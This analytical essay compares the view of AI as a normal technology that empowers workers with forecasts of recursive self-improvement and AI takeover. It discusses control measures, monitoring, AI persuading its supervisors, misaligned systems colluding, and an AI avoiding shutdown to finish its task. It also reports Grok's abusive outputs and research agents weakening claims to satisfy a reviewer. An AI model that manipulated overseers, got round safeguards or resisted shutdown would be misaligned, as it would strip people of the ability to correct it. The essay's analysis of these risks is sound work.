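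Narayanan and Kapoor chose these tasks because they think people are already close to the best possible performance. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time, however intelligent they are. Elections are much more predictable, but they also involve some chance that no amount of thought can remove. Narayanan and Kapoor call the error that results from this chance irreducible.

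Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the best humans should already be at the limit. In 1980, he says, professional pundits would have seemed the obvious candidates for the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", ordinary people who did better, and later teams of superforecasters with statistical tools did better still. He adds that evolution did not select people for skill at forecasting contests. Still, he thinks forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room for improvement.

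In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their critic has mistaken their claim for one about biology. They agree that training and tools improve people's forecasts, and that better polls would lower the irreducible error. They argue only that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple software can be nearly as accurate as possible.

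This answers the point about evolution, but not the one about history. At each earlier stage, someone could have made the same argument about the best forecasters of the day and been wrong. Their reply that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison also makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the same AI it is competing against, it can copy the AI's answers and never lose. The original wording, with its "simple automated tools", is a better test.

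AI has not clearly beaten people at forecasting by that wording. *AI is not normal technology* claims that the prediction is already proving false, and cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI and human forecasters. According to the reply, language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20 percent behind superforecasters. A straight-line projection had the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027.

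But AI could match the best people without contradicting the prediction, which rules out only a meaningful lead. Extending the straight line also assumes the point in dispute, that AI will keep improving past that level. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, AI should improve quickly while it is worse than the best people and then level off near them, whereas if Alexander is right, it should keep improving, so the two views differ mainly about what happens after 2027.

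An AI system has since won one of the 2026 Metaculus Cups, seasonal tournaments on a forecasting website. This is stronger evidence, because the AI beat people who had chosen to compete, not just members of the public. One win could still be luck, since an AI evenly matched with nine other top entrants would win about one season in ten. But the win makes it hard to deny that AI can forecast about as well as strong individuals. To refute the prediction as worded, an AI would have to beat trained teams on geopolitical questions repeatedly and by a clear margin.

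The evidence against the persuasion prediction is stronger. *AI is not normal technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But winning a debate does not mean getting anyone to act against their interests, and the study did not compare GPT-4 with trained persuaders. The paper also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. Those people did act against their own interests in the gravest way, but such cases cannot show whether a trained human would have been more or less persuasive.

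Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to a real test in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

These are trained humans, and "nearly three times" is a meaningful margin. The donations were also actions, not just changes of opinion. But giving to charity may not be against a person's self-interest, since it costs the donor money but many donors are glad to have given. Handing savings to a fraudster would be a clearer case, but testing that would be unethical. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore say that the prediction still holds as worded.

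The reasoning behind it holds up less well. If professional persuaders were already close to the best possible performance, an AI should not have done nearly three times as well as canvassers at their own job. Someone could still argue that persuading people against their interests is different because people resist it, but that argument covers only one kind of persuasion and gives little support to the general view that AI can rarely do much better than people.

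The result also matters for control, since the people who supervise AI can be persuaded too. It suggests that relying on them to be as hard for AI to persuade as they are for other people is unwise, though it does not show that a system could talk them into releasing it.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to adoption. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the guide, they say these arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. They do not base their case for safety on slow diffusion, so anyone who cites their forecast about work as evidence that AI is safe is making a different argument from theirs. The two arguments do share an important premise, that superintelligence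 is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

Proponents of this view think discussions of control concentrate too much on two extremes. One is to align the model and then trust it to make safe decisions. The other is to have a person approve every decision, which removes most of the benefit of automation. The person soon starts approving everything without looking, or the firm loses business to a competitor with fewer checks. Engineers already use many methods that fall between these extremes. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves unusually. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires.

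Some safeguards work whatever an AI is trying to do. Suppose a company uses AI to pay its suppliers but allows payments only to approved accounts, sets a daily limit and sends unusual invoices to a clerk. If the AI were badly misaligned and tried to send money elsewhere, the bank would refuse the transfer. Stock markets already use similar safeguards. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

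The same approach applies to misuse. A model asked to write a friendly email from a bank cannot verify whether the sender works there. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to banks, but accepting them would help some criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can catch the fraud later, when there is more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor state the general point in the title of a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They accept that alignment has made chatbots less offensive and can deter casual misuse, but they think it is inherently weak against determined attackers.

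They expect companies to adopt such safeguards partly out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. Alexander and his colleagues offer a counterexample from July 2025, when the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. The episode shows that the market may tolerate failures that mainly harm other people. It does not show that companies will be careless everywhere, because an offensive chatbot costs its owner much less than a payment system that loses money.

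The AI Futures Project also accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better, but doubts that it would hold against systems far more capable than the people who designed the safeguards. Both sides therefore agree about the payment system but disagree about whether AI will ever be able to get round the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor rely here on their view that superintelligence is not a real prospect. They updated their views on control in September 2026, after a series of incidents.

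Their original position also covers only a limited period. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today, and say they do not know what comes after it. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. That limit is reasonable for a forecast, but it means they offer no assurance about the period that worries many safety researchers most.

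### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, meaning that more research might show there was never any danger. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and further observations settled it. They contrast misalignment with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from events that haven't happened yet.

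Alexander and his colleagues doubt that the distinction is so clear, because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 below 16 percent, and another quarter put it above 40 percent. Alexander's group also notes that in early 2020 some people thought a global COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for. Their point holds even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the two kinds of uncertainty, because a risk that may turn out to be zero may also turn out to be large, which is why astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4.

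Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments build resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm. The main alternative is nonproliferation, or restricting who may have powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one company's model leaks, or a foreign laboratory releases an equally capable one, the defence fails everywhere at once. Narayanan adds in his slides that the shock would be more sudden because nobody would have practised dealing with the technology.

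Someone might use a chatbot to make a virus, for example. A restrictive policy would keep capable models away from the public, while one aimed at resilience might screen orders for synthetic DNA, test sewage for new diseases and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, and they would still work if a model leaked.

They also fear that limiting advanced AI to a few companies under close government supervision would give those companies and officials enormous influence over everyone else, even if it reduced the danger from AI itself. Narayanan, whose view here is close to Acemoglu's, advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He therefore wants governments to strengthen the free press and fair labour markets, and to encourage the spread of AI.

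Governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. The 2026 essay attributes this partly to slow federal institutions and partly to politics, since acting against a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if policymakers do not invest in resilience, they may later have to adopt harsher and less effective measures.

Resilience is a good policy for misuse and accidents, where a society can suffer harm and recover. It is less useful after a takeover, which would remove people's ability to organise a recovery. It could still make a takeover less likely, since well-protected power grids and banks are harder for anyone to seize, including an AI system. A government could strengthen hospitals and computer networks while also restricting the most dangerous models for a few years, which would give it more time to finish the work.

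### LeCun's different grounds

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, dismisses takeover for two reasons that have little to do with diffusion. First, he does not think today's methods will lead to human-level intelligence, and Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he called large language models "not a viable path" to it. But he expects other methods to succeed eventually, so this is mainly a reason to expect the danger later. His second reason would apply to any method. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Animals compete for survival and status because evolution gave them those drives, and engineers need not build them into machines. This is a good answer to the idea that a clever machine would want power for its own sake, but a weaker one to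 the worry that it might seek power as a means to something else. A system whose only goal is to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task.

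## The case that empowered workers are a passing stage

Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI makes many people more capable today, but they don't expect this to last. They think that in most kinds of work, people will eventually add nothing to what AI can do alone, as happened with human partners in chess, and that AI research will be among the first.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project predicted that AI would begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. It called this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, because the resulting systems might do many things that now seem beyond AI.

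### From assistant to takeover

The argument begins with programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The argument assumes that AI can learn the whole job, including what researchers call taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is close to this, and they have helped test whether it is.

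Automated research then has to speed up progress. This assumes that AI gets better at finding ideas faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and that a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't hold research back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project replies that its own model has no such moment either, and that a gradual process can still be fast. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to think that self-improvement will be fast.

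We may not be able to tell from the pace of AI progress whether empowered workers are a passing stage. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and it can become self-amplifying before it visibly accelerates. It can also stop being self-amplifying if research becomes difficult enough.

Strong AGI requires gains in AI research to carry over to other work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think these gains may not carry over, at least at first. AI might improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and remain mediocre at running a hospital ward. But they add that a system built for narrow tasks might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help it with nearly everything.

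Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI would suddenly transform society once it passed some threshold of capability. They claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, and the AI Futures Project responds with a 2017 parody that uses the same style of argument to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define, since a long, thin snake is larger than a person in one sense and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. The parody answers the charge of incoherence, though it doesn't show that anyone can build a superintelligence.

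Strong AGI would probably end the period of empowered workers even if people kept control of it. A takeover has two further requirements, one of which is that people hand over important decisions. Kokotajlo's group expects governments and armed forces to do this because they fear falling behind rivals. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Neither figure shows that officials let AI make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep limiting and checking AI systems, but they leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission if the pressure to hand over decisions is strongest in the armed forces.

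Some people expect humans to hand control to AI even if alignment succeeds. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz opposes giving the future to AI, but he thinks that once a superintelligence exists, all the known alternatives look worse in some way. He concludes that it is not enough for a company to say it does not plan a handover.

Finally, the systems must be misaligned and strong enough to defeat their safeguards. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal. Kokotajlo's group uses this to argue that adding AI defenders doesn't help if all of them are misaligned. LeCun disputes that AI would have any drive to dominate, and Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary engineering safeguards can work.

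A chain of five uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. For the total to fall below 1 percent, the steps would have to average less than about 40 percent each. So a person can doubt every step and still have good reason for concern.

### Why labour statistics would lag

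On this view, most workers would be among the last to notice, because laboratories use their best systems themselves before selling them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of AI, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A law firm could not have bought these models or reorganised its work around them.

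The public record can mislead for the same reason. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. He thinks that argument fails once internal models are included.

The lag matters because the dangerous period might be short. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which coding is fully automated and superintelligence is built within a single year. Many of that year's employment statistics would be published after the year had ended.

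Even jobs in the laboratories might be a poor guide to what AI can do. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher compares AI working without people to people working without AI. A company could have such an AI and keep all its staff, perhaps because people and AI together still did slightly better. Cunningham and his colleagues similarly write that AI may be able to do research as cheaply and as well as people while companies still employ people to do it.

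Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI research will soon run away in this way. They think labour statistics have a 90 percent chance of being calm in 2026 if it does, and a 95 percent chance if it doesn't. When the statistics turn out calm, they should lower their 20 percent to about 19. Another ten years of calm would be strong evidence against the dates that Kokotajlo's group gives. But people who predict calm almost until the end can't cite it as support for their view, so they need evidence from inside the laboratories.

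Some of that evidence links augmentation to takeover. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, and its tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the company's current acceleration. AI researchers may be the most augmented workers of all. If the self-improvement argument is right, helping them work faster, unlike helping nurses, brings strong AGI closer.

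### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put it at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

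The horizon must double a little more than three times to go from 16 hours to 160, which is about a month of full-time work. That takes about 10 months at the faster of those two rates and about 21 at the slower one.

The measurements have also become less reliable as models improve. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with the tasks it had.

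It is also unclear how long a horizon AI would need to replace a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this uncertainty a huge weakness of their earlier forecasts and say perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. A programmer's job includes remembering why a colleague rejected an idea last year, and a model could complete very long test tasks without being able to do that. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

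### What the companies say about themselves

Most of the figures on that speed-up come from the companies. The table gives some of the main ones, all of them self-reported.

| Figure | Company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26 percent of AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February | Anthropic | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Engineers merged about 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic | Count of lines of code |
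| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for 2025 models | Anthropic | Its own comparison |
| Staff were about 4 times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Staff estimates |
| The share of research computing that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | Its own records |

People still supervised the work that Claude "led." Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Lines of code are a weak measure too, because a programmer can solve the same problem with a short program or a long one.

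METR's November assessment is the best outside check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not explain the change. An earlier Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

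*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. Results range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR itself adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

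Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. That may well be true, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

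### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can use AI to work twice as fast without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. To keep raising its efficiency by the same percentage each year, it now has to make improvements twice as fast. If better AI lets it make them only 1.5 times as fast, efficiency growth slows, but if it can make them 2.5 times as fast, growth speeds up. In older industries from farming to semiconductors, this feedback has been too weak to sustain growth on its own, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

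Automating all AI research might not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, no explosion happens if each improvement makes the next one much harder. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion.

They express the condition as a product of three quantities:

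*return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better methods on AI > 1*

They set the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better methods on AI capability at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The remaining quantity then has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

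Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. A rise of 15 percent per point would have made research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period, and they think the fourfold estimate is too high.

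But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing. In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If their productivity really doubled and the internal model was less than about five points better than Mythos 5, the effect per point would exceed the 15 percent mark. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

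### When agents do the whole project

For the loop to run without people, AI has to do more than assist. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using two research papers that were not yet public. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, along with six days, $3,000 in model credit, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

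The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their own software environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven people surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When an AI reviewer kept rejecting their drafts, they added caveats and weakened their claims instead of starting again. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, and both left more than half their credit unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects with similar results, although it spent all its credit in just over two days.

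Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the study, and the result suits their position. But their co-authors include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, and the study's account of the papers leaves little doubt that they were poor. A bigger limitation is that laboratories already have better models. The AI reviewer is also a reason to expect improvement, because if AI can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research. However, the reviewer rejected everything in this study and might have rejected good work too.

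The study and METR's assessment are compatible. An assistant with no taste can still make researchers much faster, because they supply the taste themselves. So AI may already be accelerating research considerably while still being some way from replacing researchers. McCandlish describes METR's conclusions similarly, saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

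### Bottlenecks outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the whole argument by saying that better design cannot remove outside obstacles. A model that invents a better training method still needs chips, electricity and data to use it, and for many tasks it also needs experience of the real world.

There is good evidence for this. According to an estimate that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A thousand brilliant automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Some better methods also help only in very large training runs. Political opposition can block new data centres too, and in the first three months of 2026 local opponents got at least 20 American projects cancelled.

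But AI can loosen some outside limits without redesigning itself. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to make still better models. Cunningham and his colleagues include this economic loop in their model, though they expect it to be slower than the research loop. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligence could help overcome bureaucratic obstacles. That may be true, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks bottlenecks will prevent superintelligence from being built.

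METR saw no sign of bottlenecks big enough to stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is therefore most convincing about work that depends on slow interaction with the real world, such as medicine. It is less convincing about the next year or two of AI research, where the chips are already running and a computer can check many of the results.

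### How the forecasts have moved

Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. The dates were never a consensus, and the group later moved its estimates later, then earlier again during 2026.

| Date | Forecast or assessment |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*; with more data in July, about 75 percent |
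| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Timelines became slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development |

In the February assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The November forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

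METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. They projected the new data forward in several ways and got median dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

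That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company, and one extrapolates from what its staff say about their own productivity. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Recent evidence differed so much from their model's predictions that its forecast for the following year deserves less trust, although it could be wrong in either direction.

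Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecast goes too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and wants people to prepare both for its arrival that year and for a longer wait. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

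The November dates are for capabilities, and a takeover would still require people to hand over decisions to systems that turned out to be misaligned. Lifland and his colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. They want the whole industry to pause before anyone builds one, and governments to follow with an international agreement.

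## Whether both claims can be held together

Lifland and his colleagues want the industry to pause, but they do not deny that AI helps most workers today. These opinions about the present are easy to hold together, but it is harder to say whether someone who expects AI to keep empowering workers for another ten or twenty years can also take the possibility of a takeover seriously.

### What the two groups agree on

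In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University hosted a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint statement, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November.

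Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their own view would have failed or stopped being useful. Both groups also regard alignment as unsolved and expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long the normal period will last. At the time of the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

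So all of them accept that the augmentation claim holds for a while. A 55-year-old accountant who shared Lifland's median could have expected AI to help her until she retired and still worried about what would come afterwards. The *AI 2027* group adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching the best people in many jobs to matching them in nearly all.

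The normal period may also be shorter than it looked in 2025. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a column from late 2026, reports that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics. Mathematics needs no laboratory experiments, and some of the answers may be wrong, but it would be surprising if all of them were. The columnist's bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. The statement predicted that AI would excel at hard problems while failing at routine tasks like this.

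The authors also agree on a list of policies.

| Shared recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Pay for alignment research without relying on it | Study how models reason and work internally, and develop safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned |
| Keep current AI out of critical systems | Give it no autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions |
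| Make AI companies more open | Require them to disclose safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers |
| Build expertise in government | Employ people who can evaluate models and follow how AI spreads |
| Help AI spread through the economy | Remove obstacles to useful products, without forcing AI into everything |
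| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | Get news of capabilities and safety incidents out of the companies quickly |

Kokotajlo's group supports the spread of AI partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks and other threats. People who fear a takeover therefore need not object to nurses and electricians using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen but agree that a secret one could be catastrophic.

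*Existential and/or Normal Technology* summarises a May 2025 debate in which Lifland and Kapoor agreed on the need for more transparency and more capable government. A year after the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on the measures both sides support.

### Accepting one argument without the other

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say readers can accept either their economic or their safety argument alone, because the two barely overlap. They explained the difference in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their forecast about work depends on how fast organisations change, while their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A criminal with a laptop can use a new tool without the years of reorganisation that a hospital may need.

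Some readers have held both claims. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the original essay and thought it fitted the economic evidence. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and radiologists, whom many expected AI to replace, had rising employment and pay. He then asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he favoured treating AI as abnormal with respect to its dangers. *AI is not normal technology* similarly grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but rejects their view of the technology as a whole.

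In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that job loss and existential threats were both "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were studying them.

The guide also seems to contradict this freedom to choose. It describes *AI 2027* and its own companion essay as two coherent worldviews with different accounts of cause and effect, and warns that mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". It adds that if its own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

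The view that AI will mainly empower workers can be consistent with serious concern about AI takeover, depending on why a person holds it. One possible reason is slow adoption. If law firms take until 2045 to reorganise around AI, lawyers will still be busy in 2035, however capable the best laboratory model is by then and even if it is deceiving its developers. Slow adoption does not limit what AI can do, so a takeover remains possible.

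Someone might instead expect AI to mainly empower workers because they think it will never match people who have good tools. This belief rules out strong AGI, which most accounts of takeover depend on. They could still fear that people will give a mediocre system too much power, but they couldn't consistently fear that a superior one will outwit us.

Both arguments assume that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. A reader who rejects that assumption can still believe that adoption will be slow, but cannot simply accept the forecast that people will outperform AI in many jobs for 50 years, because strong AGI would by definition learn new tasks better than people could.

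A view can also be inconsistent if it takes its timetable for AI from one worldview and its timetable for society from the other. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accuses Anthropic's chief executive of this. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, yet he wanted governments to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules once they had more evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California did not pass its transparency law, SB 53, until September 2025. If the next law took as long, by his forecast it would come after the systems it was meant to govern. Amodei could answer that a light law is better than a strict one that never passes, but his two timetables would still conflict. His later call to slow development is more consistent with his forecast.

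Someone who is unsure which worldview is right can hold both claims without contradiction, and without mixing the two worldviews. A person who gives a 70 percent chance to the normal-technology view and 30 percent to something like *AI 2027* should expect workers to do well for years and should also take a takeover seriously. Similarly, a patient waiting for a biopsy result may think her lump is probably harmless and book a holiday, but still keep her hospital appointment.

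### What a forecast about work implies about takeover

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.85 to the forecast that AI will leave workers mostly empowered until the end of 2035. They also think that a takeover before then would prove the forecast wrong. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

*probability of takeover by 2035 ≤ 1 − 0.85 = 0.15*

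The remaining 0.15 is only an upper limit on the probability of takeover, because it also has to cover futures in which people keep control of AI but lose much of their work to it. Two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben, might divide that 0.15 between the two very differently.

| | Workers mostly empowered | People keep control, but workers do badly | Takeover by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.85 | 0.149 | 0.001 |
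| Ben | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Anna and Ben give the same answer when asked whether AI will empower workers, but Ben thinks an AI takeover is 120 times as likely as Anna does.

The forecast doesn't limit the probability of a takeover after 2035, since any future could follow ten good years for workers. If Anna gave a 10 percent chance to a later takeover in the futures where workers thrive until 2035, that would add 8.5 percentage points to her total probability of takeover, which is 85 times the probability she gives to a takeover before 2035.

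Even the limit of 0.15 depends on what "empowered" means. If it means only that workers are productive and well paid, a takeover in December 2035 could come at the end of a decade in which they were both. The forecast would then be almost entirely right, and a high probability for it would not imply anything about the chance of takeover.

A person would have to be more than 99 percent sure that AI will mostly empower workers to put the chance of a takeover by 2035 below 1 percent based on this forecast alone. Acemoglu and his co-authors, who think companies are automating too much, are nowhere near that sure.

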